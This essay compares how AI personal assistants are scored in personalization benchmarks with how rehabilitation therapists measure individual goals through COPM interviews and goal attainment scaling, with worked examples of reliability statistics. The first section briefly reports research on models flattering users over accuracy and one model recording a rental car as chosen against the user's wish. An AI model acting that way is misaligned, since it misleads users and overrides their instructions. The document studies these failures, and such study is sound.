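# Measuring whether a personal assistant did a task the way this person wanted

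## What is being measured when there is no single right answer?

An AI personal assistant is a language model that uses someone's apps and accounts to carry out tasks for them, such as booking a table or answering a letter. Developers usually score these assistants on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a method for marking the results. That method usually compares each result with a specification written in advance, which works for the parts of a task that everybody agrees on but much less well for the parts that depend on who asked. Occupational therapists, who help people with an illness or disability manage everyday activities, and others in rehabilitation faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Their best-known solution, a measure whose content changes from one client to the next, dates from 1968.

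*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" as an example of how little people spell out. Suppose two people send it. Ana means the noodle place near her children's school, at half past five, for three. Ben means the restaurant where he takes clients, at eight, and if it is full he wants to be told before the assistant books anything else. An answer key with one restaurant, one time and one party size will mark a perfect booking for one of them as wrong. A looser key that accepts any restaurant booking for tomorrow will accept Ben's booking even if the assistant makes it for Ana.

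One fix is to write a separate answer key for each person. Ning and colleagues wrote one for an invented phone owner, Jordan Avery, whose 3,051 recorded activities settle some of the missing details. A language model playing Jordan supplies the others if the assistant asks. The best of seven assistants, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the criteria about carrying out the required operations but only 69.4% of those about Jordan's particular wishes. It got everything right in 47.7% of the 130 tasks, a figure that is low partly because a single mistake fails the whole task. But this marking is possible only because the designers decided what Jordan wants, and nobody has such a key for a real person in Ana's position.

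### Three things a score can mean

A good score for Ana's booking might mean that a booking now exists (completion), that Ana is pleased (satisfaction), or that this is the booking she wanted, made the way she wanted (fit). Because these often occur together, evaluators may be tempted to measure only the easiest one and use it as a proxy for the other two.

Completion is the easiest to measure, but an assistant can complete a task without meeting the user's needs, or meet those needs without being scored as completing the task. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in conversations with simulated users, which are language models that each play a person from a written profile. In one travel conversation, the user wanted to keep a rental car provisional. Gemini 3.7 recorded the car as chosen anyway, and earned full marks for the task and none for meeting the user's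 needs. Kimi asked for confirmation first and earned full marks on both. In another conversation, GPT-6 Luna put off a choice, as the user wished, and earned full marks for needs but none for the task, because the task score required a recorded choice.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *PersonaCUABench*. They had simulated users reword 74 web tasks that had fixed instructions. In 1,230 runs the assistant scored lower than it had on the original wording. In 11.2% of those runs it had stopped because the user asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the automatic checker recorded a failure even when the user got exactly what they asked for.

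Only Ana knows what she wanted, which is a reason to measure her satisfaction, but people can be satisfied because they are misinformed. In the same experiment, the simulated users believed that 56% of 800 failed action tasks were done. That share fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. Even among fully successful runs with a simulated user's own wording, only 62.7% received the top rating. These raters are language models, so the results show that satisfaction and completion can differ, but they are weak evidence of how often real people would react this way.

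The evidence from real people concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with an assistant and, in a second study, gave 198 people its feedback on their own emails. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% on a test of truthfulness when challenged, against 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version, but participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality, though a language model graded them against a general writing-exam standard, which leaves open whether each email was the one its writer wanted to send. Even so,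 it is hard to read the satisfaction ratings as a measure of how well the work went.

Asking people whether an answer was good, instead of whether it pleased them, may not help much. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a majority of people given a choice of response styles chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. Feeling understood has value, and some people may want exactly that from a conversation, but it is different from getting the right table at the right time.

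In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapt a model's advice to each user's values. To measure the fit, they had a language model rate which values each piece of advice expressed, then compared the ratings with the user's answers to a values questionnaire. They did not ask users whether the advice reflected their values because, they argue, the answers would also depend on other qualities of the response. Their method keeps flattery from affecting the score, but it assumes that a general questionnaire captures what someone wants from a particular piece of advice.

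A rating of general quality cannot replace a single right answer, because an answer can score well on it and still miss what the person wanted. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs two answers to the same question, one that meets a particular user's criteria and one that deliberately misses them. Human annotators rated the answers that missed the criteria between 4.30 and 4.72 out of 5 on average for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but below 1.5 for the personal criteria. The annotators were not the users, and the pairs were extreme by design.

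Fit is what researchers are after when they speak of personalized alignment: making an AI system act on the wants and values of the particular person it serves, not on those of an average user. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the difference as

$$\pi_s(y \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\pi_p(y \mid u, c)\right]$$

Here $\pi_p(y \mid u, c)$ is how strongly person $u$ favours response $y$ in context $c$, and $\pi_s$, the target of ordinary training, is the average of $\pi_p$ over all users. If half of all users want dinner at half past five and half want it at eight, the average gives each time a weight of one half. A system that has learned this average perfectly still cannot predict which time Ana wants. Guan and colleagues add that personal preferences count only within bounds of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that apply to everyone. On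 that definition, an assistant that pleases Ben by agreeing with something false has not served him well, even if he rates it highly.

### The same problem in rehabilitation

Drug trials in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually weakens boys' muscles, long relied on how far a boy could walk in six minutes. *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling* (Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues, 2016) points out that this test is irrelevant to a boy who already uses a wheelchair, although the same drug might help him. The same problem arises constantly in rehabilitation. After a stroke, one client wants to sign her own name again and another wants to lift his grandson, and a single test of arm strength may miss what matters to both. Broad questionnaires do not fully solve the problem. *Engaging the hearts and minds of clinicians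 in outcome measurement*, an account of outcome measurement in British rehabilitation services, notes that standard scales of everyday functioning can miss the gains a patient values most. They also have floor and ceiling effects, which means they cannot record further decline in people with the lowest score or further improvement in people with the highest.

A standard measure gives everyone the same items and scores them the same way. An individualized measure keeps the scoring method the same but sets the items separately for each person. Here, the signature and the grandson become the items, and both clients get scores on the same scale.

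Two individualized measures dominate the later clinical literature. One is goal attainment scaling (GAS), which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968 to evaluate mental health services. Before treatment starts, the client and clinician, usually together, describe five possible results for each goal, numbered from −2 to +2. The 0 level is the result they think most likely if treatment goes as planned. Afterwards, a rater records which description matches what happened.

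The Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM), which Mary Law and colleagues published in 1990, is an interview in which clients name the daily activities that matter to them and give them trouble. They rate their performance of these activities and their satisfaction with it from 1 to 10, both before and after therapy. In *Pilot testing of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure* (1994), which covered 268 clients in several countries, the median interview took 30 minutes.

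A COPM score is the client's own perception, while a GAS score records whether things went as well as people expected, so an unambitious expected level makes a good GAS score easier to reach. *Goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure in rare disease trials* explains that only the five-point format of GAS is constant, since the descriptions of the levels vary from patient to patient along with the goals. One person's +1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as another's.

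Rehabilitation researchers have also been more willing than Poole and Jahanbakhsh to trust the person's own judgment. *Goal-oriented cognitive rehabilitation in early-stage dementia*, a clinical trial protocol, favours using the client's perception of change as the primary outcome when evaluating an individual's treatment.

### Reliability, validity and responsiveness

Any of these scores could still be a poor measure. *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)* (Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues, 2016) describes the scheme that health researchers most often use to check whether a measure is good. The scheme sorts the qualities of a measure under three headings.

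Reliability is how consistent scores are when only the rater or the occasion changes. If two therapists watch the same video of a man making tea, and one scores him −1 while the other scores him +1, the score depends more on who rated him than on how he made the tea.

Validity is how far a score reflects what it is meant to measure. If satisfaction ratings rise whenever an assistant agrees with its user, they might be perfectly consistent, and so highly reliable, but still be a bad measure of whether the assistant did the task the way the user wanted.

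Responsiveness is how well a measure detects real change over time. A boy in a wheelchair who learns to move from the chair to his bed without help has made a lot of progress, but his result on the six-minute walk test does not change.

### Reading the agreement statistics

Most evidence on reliability comes as one of three statistics. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings. In its simplest form it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people rated:

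$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The ICC is 0.80 when the variance between people is 4 and the error variance is 1. If the same raters make errors of the same size in a group of more similar people, whose variance is only 1, the ICC drops to 0.50. An ICC therefore describes a measure in a particular group, and for the same amount of error it is higher when the people in that group vary more. Gaasterland and colleagues, like many reviewers in this field, treat 0.70 as the threshold for acceptable reliability.

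Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and ask researchers to say which one they used. The difference that matters most here is between consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose one rater scores three goals −1, 0 and +1, and another scores them 0, +1 and +2. The second rater always scores one point higher, so the two rank the goals identically but never give a goal the same score. The consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that a gap like this between the two ICCs is a sign of systematic bias between raters.

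Cohen's kappa is for categories, such as pass and fail. It corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 bookings and agree on 84 of the 100. We would expect them to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. If each had passed 50, the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68. When nearly everything passes, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. Mokkink and colleagues report an example from their own work, in which raters using the COSMIN checklist reached adequate agreement on 80% of its items but a kappa above 0.75 on only 6%.

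For ordered ratings, researchers use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that their LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, agreed with people on the logical quality of advice about twice as well as people agreed with one another (weighted kappas of 0.21 and 0.10). Both values are far below 0.70, so the comparison reflects how little the people agreed at least as much as it reflects the quality of the judge.

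Limits of agreement show, in the units of the scale, the range within which about 95% of the differences between two ratings of the same case fall. They are normally calculated as the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Suppose clients rate an activity from 1 to 10 on Monday and again on Friday, with no therapy in between, and the differences average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The limits are then roughly −2 and +2. If the clients vary widely, with a variance of 5.5, the ICC for the same ratings is about 0.92, which most reviewers would call excellent. But a change from 4 to 5 in one client's rating is still within the limits, so nobody can tell from the rating alone whether anything has changed.

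## How do therapists find out what a person wants?

An ICC or a kappa compares two ratings of the same thing. With an individualized measure, someone must first find out what to rate, and two people who ask may get different answers. The COPM uses an interview for this. Researchers have repeated the interview with the same clients often enough to give some idea of how much the resulting list of wants reflects the person, and how much it reflects the day and the interviewer.

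### The interview, step by step

*The Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM) in Denmark* (Enemark, 2021) traces the measure to Canadian therapists who concluded that they could not know what mattered to other people without asking them. The COPM is a semi-structured interview in which the therapist must cover self-care, productivity and leisure but can choose the questions. Self-care is what people need to do, such as washing, getting around and managing their money. Productivity is what they are obliged to do at work, at school or in the house. Leisure is what they do because they want to, such as knitting, playing tennis or seeing friends.

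In the first step, the therapist goes through these areas and collects activities. Enemark advises asking what the client would like to be able to do but currently can't do satisfactorily, rather than asking for problems. The therapist should leave causes and treatment for later. The client then rates the importance of each activity from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important) and chooses up to five to work on. These need not be the highest rated. If a client chooses a 7 over a 10, the therapist can ask why.

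The client then rates their performance of each chosen activity and their satisfaction with it, and the therapist averages the performance and satisfaction ratings separately. The client repeats the ratings after therapy, ideally without either person looking at the old scores.

*Interrater Reliability of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM) Within Geriatric Rehabilitation* (Plecht, van Luijk and colleagues, 2025) includes the lists that five older Dutch patients arrived at in this way. The list below is one patient's real list, but the name Marta and the scores are invented.

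| Activity | Importance | Performance before | Satisfaction before | Performance after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Washing clothes, ironing, dusting | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Shopping | 8 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Walking | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Washing and dressing | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | | **3.4** | **3.2** | **6.0** | **7.0** |

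Marta's performance score rises by 2.6 points and her satisfaction score by 3.8. Earlier versions of the manual treated a two-point change as significant, but the current one does not. Marta's importance ratings help her choose her five activities but don't affect the averages, so a three-point gain on walking, which she rated 10, counts the same as a three-point gain on an activity she rated 6.

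The interview has separate ratings for performance and satisfaction because people can do something badly and not mind, or do it fairly well and hate how it goes. Marta rates her housework 3 for performance and 7 for satisfaction, because her daughter now does the ironing and she is happy with that. She rates washing and dressing 6 for performance and 2 for satisfaction, because she manages but it takes an hour and wears her out. A therapist who saw only the performance ratings would prioritize housework over washing and dressing, the opposite of what Marta wants.

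How often this happens is less clear. *Systematic review of measurement properties of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure* (de Waal, Haaksma and colleagues, 2022) covers 13 studies of mostly older patients. In most of the studies that reported averages for both performance and satisfaction, the two were close. The exceptions were 50 patients in an Australian hospital, who rated their satisfaction higher than their performance (7.4 and 3.8 on average), and 109 Danish patients, who rated their satisfaction lower (2.7 and 3.6). Averages can also hide differences within a person. Marta's averages are almost equal, at 3.4 and 3.2, even though her ratings for two of the five activities are four points apart.

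Some clients find it hard to score an activity, especially one they haven't tried since they fell ill. Someone who has not left the ground floor since breaking a hip can only guess how well she climbs stairs. Enemark therefore wants clients to score only activities they have performed in their current condition.

### What the interview finds that a questionnaire misses

All this takes more effort than handing someone a form, but the best argument for it is how varied the answers are. In *Looking into the Content of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM)* (Enemark Larsen, Wehberg and Christensen, 2020), therapists interviewed 112 clients of a Danish hospital and a rehabilitation centre. (Enemark Larsen is the Enemark mentioned earlier.) The clients prioritized 495 problems. After the researchers merged equivalent problems, 224 remained, twice the number of clients. Showering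 came up most often, 37 times, but the list also includes running a café, building model aircraft, and going out in the morning to inspect the garden. A questionnaire that covered every problem would need 224 questions, and nearly all of them would be irrelevant to any one client.

The usual way around this is to make the questions more general. A companion paper, *The Validity of the Danish Version of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, compared clients' priorities on that measure with their priorities on the Occupational Self-Assessment, which asks people to pick four things they want to change from 21 fixed statements such as "work towards my goals". The two sets of priorities partly overlapped. When a group of therapists tried to sort the 21 statements into self-care, productivity and leisure, they hardly agreed, because a statement broad enough to apply to everybody could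 belong in any of the three. Knowing that Marta wants to "work towards her goals" would also not tell anyone what she needs help with.

Low overlap with questionnaires does not prove that an interview is good, since an interview that produced random answers would also disagree with every questionnaire. Verkerk, Wolf and colleagues provide a more useful comparison in *The reproducibility and validity of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*. They interviewed the parents of 80 young children with disabilities and found many problems, particular to one child, that standard instruments do not assess. Parents did not mention many of these problems in response to a simple open-ended question either. People seem to need someone to ask about each area of their day before they remember what bothers them. An assistant that ends its questions to Ana with "anything else I should know?" is relying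 on the kind of question that failed to bring up many of these parents' problems.

### Does the interview find the same wants twice?

A few days after her first interview, Marta had a second one with a different therapist. Her second list again included shopping, walking, and washing and dressing, but walking longer distances and visiting friends for coffee had replaced stairs and housework. Another patient's two lists had nothing in common. The first had walking and making a sandwich, and the second had driving a mobility scooter, morning care with a partner, making coffee, dealing with the dishwasher and going to the toilet.

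These were two of the 26 patients, with an average age of 79, whom Plecht and colleagues followed on two rehabilitation wards. The interviews were two to five days apart, with little or no therapy in between, and 65% of the prioritized problems matched. They compare this with an earlier Dutch study by Eyssen and colleagues, in which 66% matched for younger outpatients, with an average age of 47, interviewed about a week apart. The figures are higher for parents. In the study by Verkerk and colleagues, 80% of the problems that parents prioritized with one therapist came up again with another. *The Arabic Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (Arabic-COPM) in Pediatric Rehabilitation* (Hadoush, Sweileh and Almasri, 2026) reports that 100 parents in Jordan repeated 338 of 460 problems (73.5%).

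*The reliability of the Danish version of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure* is the outlier. Its 151 clients each had two interviews, ten days apart on average, and only 338 of the 823 problems they prioritized (41%) came up in both.

Much of this gap probably comes from how the repeats were counted. Marta repeated three of her five problems, or 60%. But her two lists together contain seven different problems, and three out of seven is 43%. The Danish researchers seem to have counted the second way. If 823 were the total number of problems named in all 302 interviews, clients would have chosen fewer than three each time, but the 112 Danish clients in the content study chose 4.4 on average. If 823 is instead the number of different problems, counted separately for each client, then the Danish clients repeated about 58% of a typical list. That is still the lowest of the five figures,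 but not by much.

The other percentages are also less certain than they look, because someone has to decide which problems count as the same. Plecht and colleagues matched "showering" with "taking care of myself", and "doing volunteer work" with "going to the archive", but not "walking" with "going to the toilet". A stricter reader would have found less overlap. Some matches could also happen by chance. Showering came up 37 times among 112 Danish clients, so two strangers' lists would sometimes both include it, and a raw percentage doesn't correct for that. Hadoush and colleagues calculated kappas, which do correct for it, for whether the two interviews put problems in the same broad area, and found only slight to fair agreement. But more than 80% of the problems were in one area, so the low kappas may not mean much.

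Still, something like a third of what people say they want most is missing when somebody asks again. Why?

Their wants may have changed. Plecht and colleagues interviewed people who had just arrived on a ward, often after an orthopaedic or neurological problem, and who were still finding out what they could no longer do. These patients prioritized 112 problems in the first interview and 125 in the second, perhaps because the first had set them thinking. Plecht and colleagues suggest waiting until the second week. *Examining minimal important change of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure* also attributes the limited overlap to patients' changing perceptions.

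This can't be the whole explanation, because Hadoush and colleagues did both interviews on the same day. A parent's hopes for a child with cerebral palsy are unlikely to change much in a few hours, and the parents could presumably remember their first answers, which should have made the lists more alike. Even so, about a quarter of the problems on the first list were not on the second.

The limit of five may explain a good deal of the rest. Suppose someone wants seven things about equally and picks five of them at random at each interview. On average, the number that appear on both lists will be

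$$\frac{5 \times 5}{7} \approx 3.6$$

which is 71% of the list. With eight things it is 63%. Nothing about this person has changed between the interviews, and neither therapist has influenced anything. The 26 Dutch patients mentioned 355 problems over their two interviews, or about seven each time, so the example is not far-fetched. Real people don't choose at random, of course, and the same percentages could arise in other ways. But it means that an overlap of two-thirds is compatible with perfectly stable wants.

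Whether this makes the COPM a poor measure depends on what someone uses it for. Marta rates the same five activities before and after therapy, so the comparison is still valid even if another interview would have produced a different list. Her average scores would probably also vary less between interviews than the lists do. Plecht and colleagues found that scores from the two interviews agreed only moderately, but better than they had expected from the overlap in problems. The list does change the therapy, because one therapist would practise stairs with Marta and the other would help her get to a friend's house for coffee. Both could then report success on her own terms. But it would be a mistake to treat either list as complete and conclude from the first one that Marta does not care about seeing her friends. It would also be a mistake to treat any record of Ana's preferences as complete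 if an assistant built it from a single conversation.

### How much does the helper shape the goal?

Marta mentioned the coffee only to the second interviewer, who did not work on her ward. One case doesn't prove it, but people may mostly tell ward staff about things they expect the staff to fix. Plecht and colleagues cite earlier research in which older patients sometimes deferred to professionals' expertise and seemed unused to identifying their own problems.

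The most direct test would be whether people name more of the same problems when the same therapist interviews them twice than when two different therapists do. The Danish reliability study included both arrangements, and Plecht and colleagues quote an overlap of 39% for what appears to be the group with two different therapists. The overlap for all clients was 41%, so it can't have been much higher with a single therapist, perhaps 44%. That would suggest that changing the interviewer makes little difference to which problems people name. This is only weak evidence, however, because the two groups were different people, and those who saw the same therapist twice were older on average and initially rated their performance higher.

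There is better evidence that therapists affect how narrowly clients describe a problem. The COPM is supposed to record whole activities, such as getting dressed. Enemark Larsen and colleagues judged that 36% of their 224 problems were narrower, such as putting on socks, tying knots or getting up from a chair. They suspect that some therapists steer clients toward precise problems because these are easier to rescore. The manual had encouraged this by giving such examples in an appendix, which was removed in 2019. According to Enemark, therapists in municipal services were more willing to let clients set the direction and more often recorded whole activities. Hospital therapists who saw themselves as the experts thought it unethical to let clients decide, and often recorded narrower problems.

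The patients differed as well as the therapists. Someone who has just had hand surgery may really care about fastening buttons. The classification is also unreliable, since the six occupational therapists who sorted the problems by level had low agreement (kappa = 0.30). Differences in either patients or therapists could also explain why 58% of the problems named by rehabilitation inpatients concerned self-care, a much larger share than among people recovering from a knee replacement. The inpatients were 77 on average, and many probably did struggle to wash. But self-care is also what occupational therapists are known for, and Enemark Larsen and colleagues accept that the therapists' own preferences may have influenced the result.

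*Clinical Utility of the Danish Version of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure* reports interviews with 16 therapists from hospitals and municipal services that also support this. Enemark summarises such research as showing that how people use the COPM depends more on the therapist's understanding of it than on the client or the setting. Some influence is hard to avoid even in a programme designed to let clients choose. Kessler (2019) examined transcripts of 12 goal-setting sessions with stroke survivors in such a programme, and part of the groundwork in each session was establishing what a goal had to look like.

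The obvious remedy is to make interviews more uniform, and *Reducing Inter-rater Discrepancies During Administration of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM)* (Moore, 2026) describes a standard manual written for that purpose. The manual may well make therapists' lists more alike, but greater overlap would not by itself show that the lists had come closer to what the client wants, because two therapists who ask the same leading question will also get matching answers.

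*From Goals to Gains* (Iovoli, Rieger and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the helper's influence, comes from psychotherapy. It analysed the goals of 645 patients who received cognitive-behavioural therapy from 105 trainee therapists at a German university clinic. During the first six to eight sessions, patient and therapist together chose up to five goals from a checklist, then adapted them to the person. The study measured how much of the variation in these choices was between therapists rather than between patients of the same therapist. If patients arrived with their goals already formed, and the clinic assigned them to therapists more or less at random, the share between therapists should be close to zero.

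It was zero for goals about relationships with other people, about 15% for personal growth, such as becoming more self-confident, and about 20% for how varied a patient's goals were. It was 40% for goals about symptoms, which is the paper's most striking figure but also its least certain. All but 25 of the 645 patients chose at least one symptom goal, so the estimate depends on which therapists those 25 happened to see. Some therapists may also have received different kinds of patients, although adjusting for age, gender and initial symptoms only lowered the figure from 43% to 40%.

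The goals also reflected patients' own difficulties. Those with more interpersonal problems were more likely to choose a goal about relationships, and those with more symptoms of depression were more likely to choose one about meaning or identity. So therapists do not dictate the goals, but for some kinds of goal, the choice apparently depends a good deal on which therapist the patient has.

Patients did not seem to notice, or at least not to mind, since differences between therapists accounted for none of the variation in their satisfaction at the end of treatment. However, average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 4, which left little room for differences. If a therapist did talk someone into a goal that was not really theirs, a satisfaction rating at the end would probably not reveal it.

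## How is a personal goal turned into a scale?

When Marta rates her walking 4 out of 10, nobody else can check the number, because only she knows what a 4 means. Goal attainment scaling (GAS) avoids this by defining each of five levels in writing, precisely enough for a stranger to watch Marta walk and pick the level that fits. Whoever writes the levels has to turn her wish into something observable and also predict how far she will get. Both are hard, but the prediction causes most of the problems.

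### Writing the five levels

Krasny-Pacini, Hiebel and colleagues (2013), in *Goal Attainment Scaling in rehabilitation*, describe a step-by-step method, which they credit to Bovend'Eerdt's group. Suppose Marta's therapist starts with walking, one of the items on her COPM list. The therapist asks what Marta hopes for and what her surroundings are like, and learns that she wants to reach a shop 300 metres away, along a street with nowhere to sit. They choose a behaviour to represent the goal, walking from the front door towards the shop. They record what help Marta needs (a walking frame) and how well she does with it (100 metres before she has to stop). Then they set a date for the final assessment, say in six weeks.

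The therapist then writes the levels so that each step changes either the help or the performance, but never both. If the scale went straight from 100 metres with the frame to 200 metres with a stick, no level would describe Marta walking 250 metres with the frame. *Proposal of criteria for appraising Goal Attainment Scales used as outcome measures* (Krasny-Pacini, Evans and colleagues, 2016) gives a published example of this fault. At −1, the client consistently uses at most one coping skill and feels depressed and angry more than 40% of the time. At 0, the client uses two or three skills and feels that way 25–40% of the time. Someone who uses three skills but still feels depressed and angry half the time fits neither level.

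The scale below comes from the 2013 paper. A brain injury had left a child with a stiff elbow and a bent wrist, and the child wanted to eat without help more easily.

| Level | Eating a bowl of mashed potatoes with a spoon, without help |
|---|---|
| −2 (starting point) | Starts the bowl but can't finish it |
| −1 | Finishes it, but takes more than 15 minutes |
| 0 (expected level) | Finishes it in 11 to 15 minutes |
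| +1 | Finishes it in 7 to 11 minutes |
| +2 | Eats at about the same speed as the other children in the family |

The child had occupational therapy, a splint and an injection of botulinum toxin, which relaxes stiff muscles. Four months later the child could finish the bowl, but never in under 15 minutes, so the score was −1.

The 2016 paper quotes two of these levels as a model of sticking to one dimension. Most of the scale is easy to apply, but it has small faults. A child who takes exactly 11 minutes fits both 0 and +1, and a stranger can't score +2 without knowing how fast the siblings eat. Such slips are hard to avoid. McDougall and King (2007), in *Goal Attainment Scaling*, a training manual for children's therapists, warn against overlaps and gaps between levels. But in their own sample handwriting scale, 0 covers 11 to 25 correct letters and +1 covers 16 to 20. The 25 is presumably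 a misprint for 15.

McDougall and King are slightly less strict about keeping a scale to one dimension. They allow a second if the scale would otherwise stop being meaningful, as long as the two don't change at the same time. In one of their examples, a client walks from the library to the classroom in less time at each level up to 0, and with less help at each level above it.

Finding something to observe can be harder than writing the levels. If a client wants a better memory, the 2016 paper suggests counting how many medicines the client takes on time without a reminder. For anger, Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation*, prefer a diary of outbursts to asking whether the client controlled it 75% of the time, since nobody can observe a person all day. These substitutes are reasonable but narrower than the original wish. Steenbeek's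 group in the Netherlands, whose scales are among the most precise in the field, tested one girl's walking on uneven ground by having her step barefoot between the rungs of a ladder for 8 metres. Two raters would probably agree on how fast she did it, but the scale would not show whether she also got better at walking on a beach.

Researchers disagree about how much of the scale to write in advance. In the 1968 method, as Gaasterland and colleagues describe it, the expected level and at least two others had to be specific enough for an independent observer to score. Lynne Turner-Stokes, a British rehabilitation physician, developed a shorter version called GAS-light. The clinician describes only the starting point and the goal, then later judges whether the client exceeded the goal by a little (+1) or a lot (+2). This is quick but depends heavily on the clinician's opinion. Most researchers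 want all five levels written in advance. Steenbeek's group reports that this takes 45 minutes on average, while others report 10 to 12 minutes per scale.

When the levels are described in more detail, a client is also more likely to improve in a way that none of them covers. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues mention a patient whose goal was to walk to the bakery and who instead began baking bread at home. They suggest describing only −2, 0 and +2, and scoring anything in between as −1 or +1. They say unpublished data suggest this is more reliable than describing all five levels. That would be surprising, and nobody can assess it until the data appear. The compromise would help with scoring a patient who walks better but no farther, but not the patient who bakes at home and no longer needs to walk to the bakery.

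### Where to put the starting point

The child starts at −2 on the mashed-potato scale. Many therapists would have set the starting point at −1, and this choice affects what the score can show.

If the starting point is −2, the scale can't record deterioration. If the child had lost the ability to hold a spoon, the score would still have been −2. Turner-Stokes therefore uses −1 as the starting point whenever deterioration is plausible, and McDougall and King recommend the same for progressive conditions. For a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for example, decline is the most likely outcome, so the scale needs a level below the starting point.

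But if the starting point is −1, the scale has no level for partial progress. A child who still can't finish the bowl and a child who now finishes it in 20 minutes both fall short of the expected level without getting worse, so both score −1. The four months of progress in the example would have been scored as no change. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues say this situation is common, and they recommend starting everyone at −2, partly so that all clients have the same number of levels to climb.

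Steenbeek proposed keeping −2 as the starting point and adding a −3 for deterioration. This solves both problems, but it doesn't work with the T-score, the usual formula for combining a person's goal ratings. Others have moved the starting point to 0. *Exploring Goal Attainment Scaling Among Occupational Therapy Students* (Alduraidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such study, of sensory clothing for autistic children, which used two levels for improvement and two for decline. This records change clearly, but the score no longer shows whether the child did as well as expected.

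Any of these could work if everyone in a study did the same, but often they don't. In *Exploratory Evaluation for Functional Changes of Six-Month Systematic Non-Invasive Electrical Stimulation*, a study of children with cerebral palsy, therapists could start a goal at either −1 or −2, and the researchers then converted the results to T-scores. A child who reached the expected level would have climbed one level or two, depending on where the therapist had started the goal.

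### Choosing the expected level

The other levels on the scale depend on what the writer puts at 0. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues found that some guides define 0 as the least that client and therapist would both accept, some as what the client will most likely achieve, and some as what the client can achieve without exceptional effort. These can be quite different; after a severe stroke, for example, the most likely result may be worse than anything the client would accept. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues combine the definitions by setting 0 at the clinically relevant progress that this patient will most probably make in a stated time with a stated treatment.

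The definition has to include the time and the treatment because the forecast depends on both. A child with cerebral palsy may have a realistic chance of walking without an aid in a year but none in a month. The chance also depends on whether the child can get surgery, intensive physiotherapy or repeated injections. In a trial, the writers need to know whether to predict the result of the new treatment or of ordinary care, and at which visit. Most trial protocols leave this out. The 2016 paper cites one trial that assessed children at 13 different times without reporting which time the expected level referred to.

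The inventors of GAS also wanted most results to be 0, with scores of −2 and +2 occurring in only 5–10% of similar clients. This target is hard to reconcile with the advice to start everyone at −2. If −2 means no improvement, nearly everyone has to improve at least a little to meet the target. Expecting that would be very optimistic for many long-term conditions, so a therapist who followed both pieces of advice would have to choose small goals.

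A client and therapist may disagree about how much progress to expect. Suppose a man with a serious brain injury insists that he will be back at his old job full time in three months, but his therapist thinks two mornings a week is the most he can hope for. People who are unaware of their own difficulties often set goals like this, and arguing about them can use up the whole session. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues describe how some clinicians put the client's wish at +2 and the therapist's realistic goal at 0, so that the two can agree on what to work on even if they expect different results.

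This breaks one of the original rules, that every level must be achievable. If nobody believes the man can reach +2, his scale in effect has only four levels, and his best possible score is +1. That seems to matter little in a clinic, where the scale is mainly a way of planning the work together. In a trial, it would make the scores harder to interpret, especially if one group contained more such patients than the other. The old job could instead be kept as a long-term aim, outside the scale, with scales written for steps towards it.

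Aiming for a zero can also discourage clients, so Bard-Pondarré and colleagues draw the five levels as a staircase, and clinicians using GAS-light record the result in words instead of numbers.

### Why easy goals inflate results

If the therapist in the mashed-potato example had been more cautious and made "finishes it, but takes more than 15 minutes" the expected level, the child would have scored 0 instead of −1 for eating the same way. If every therapist in a clinic is this cautious, every score goes up by a level and no patient is any better off. Some critics have concluded that GAS measures how well therapists predict results more than the results themselves. In *Upper limb international spasticity study*, Turner-Stokes, Fheodoroff and colleagues (2013) partly accept this and describe GAS as a measure of "the achievement of intention", to use alongside standard measures.

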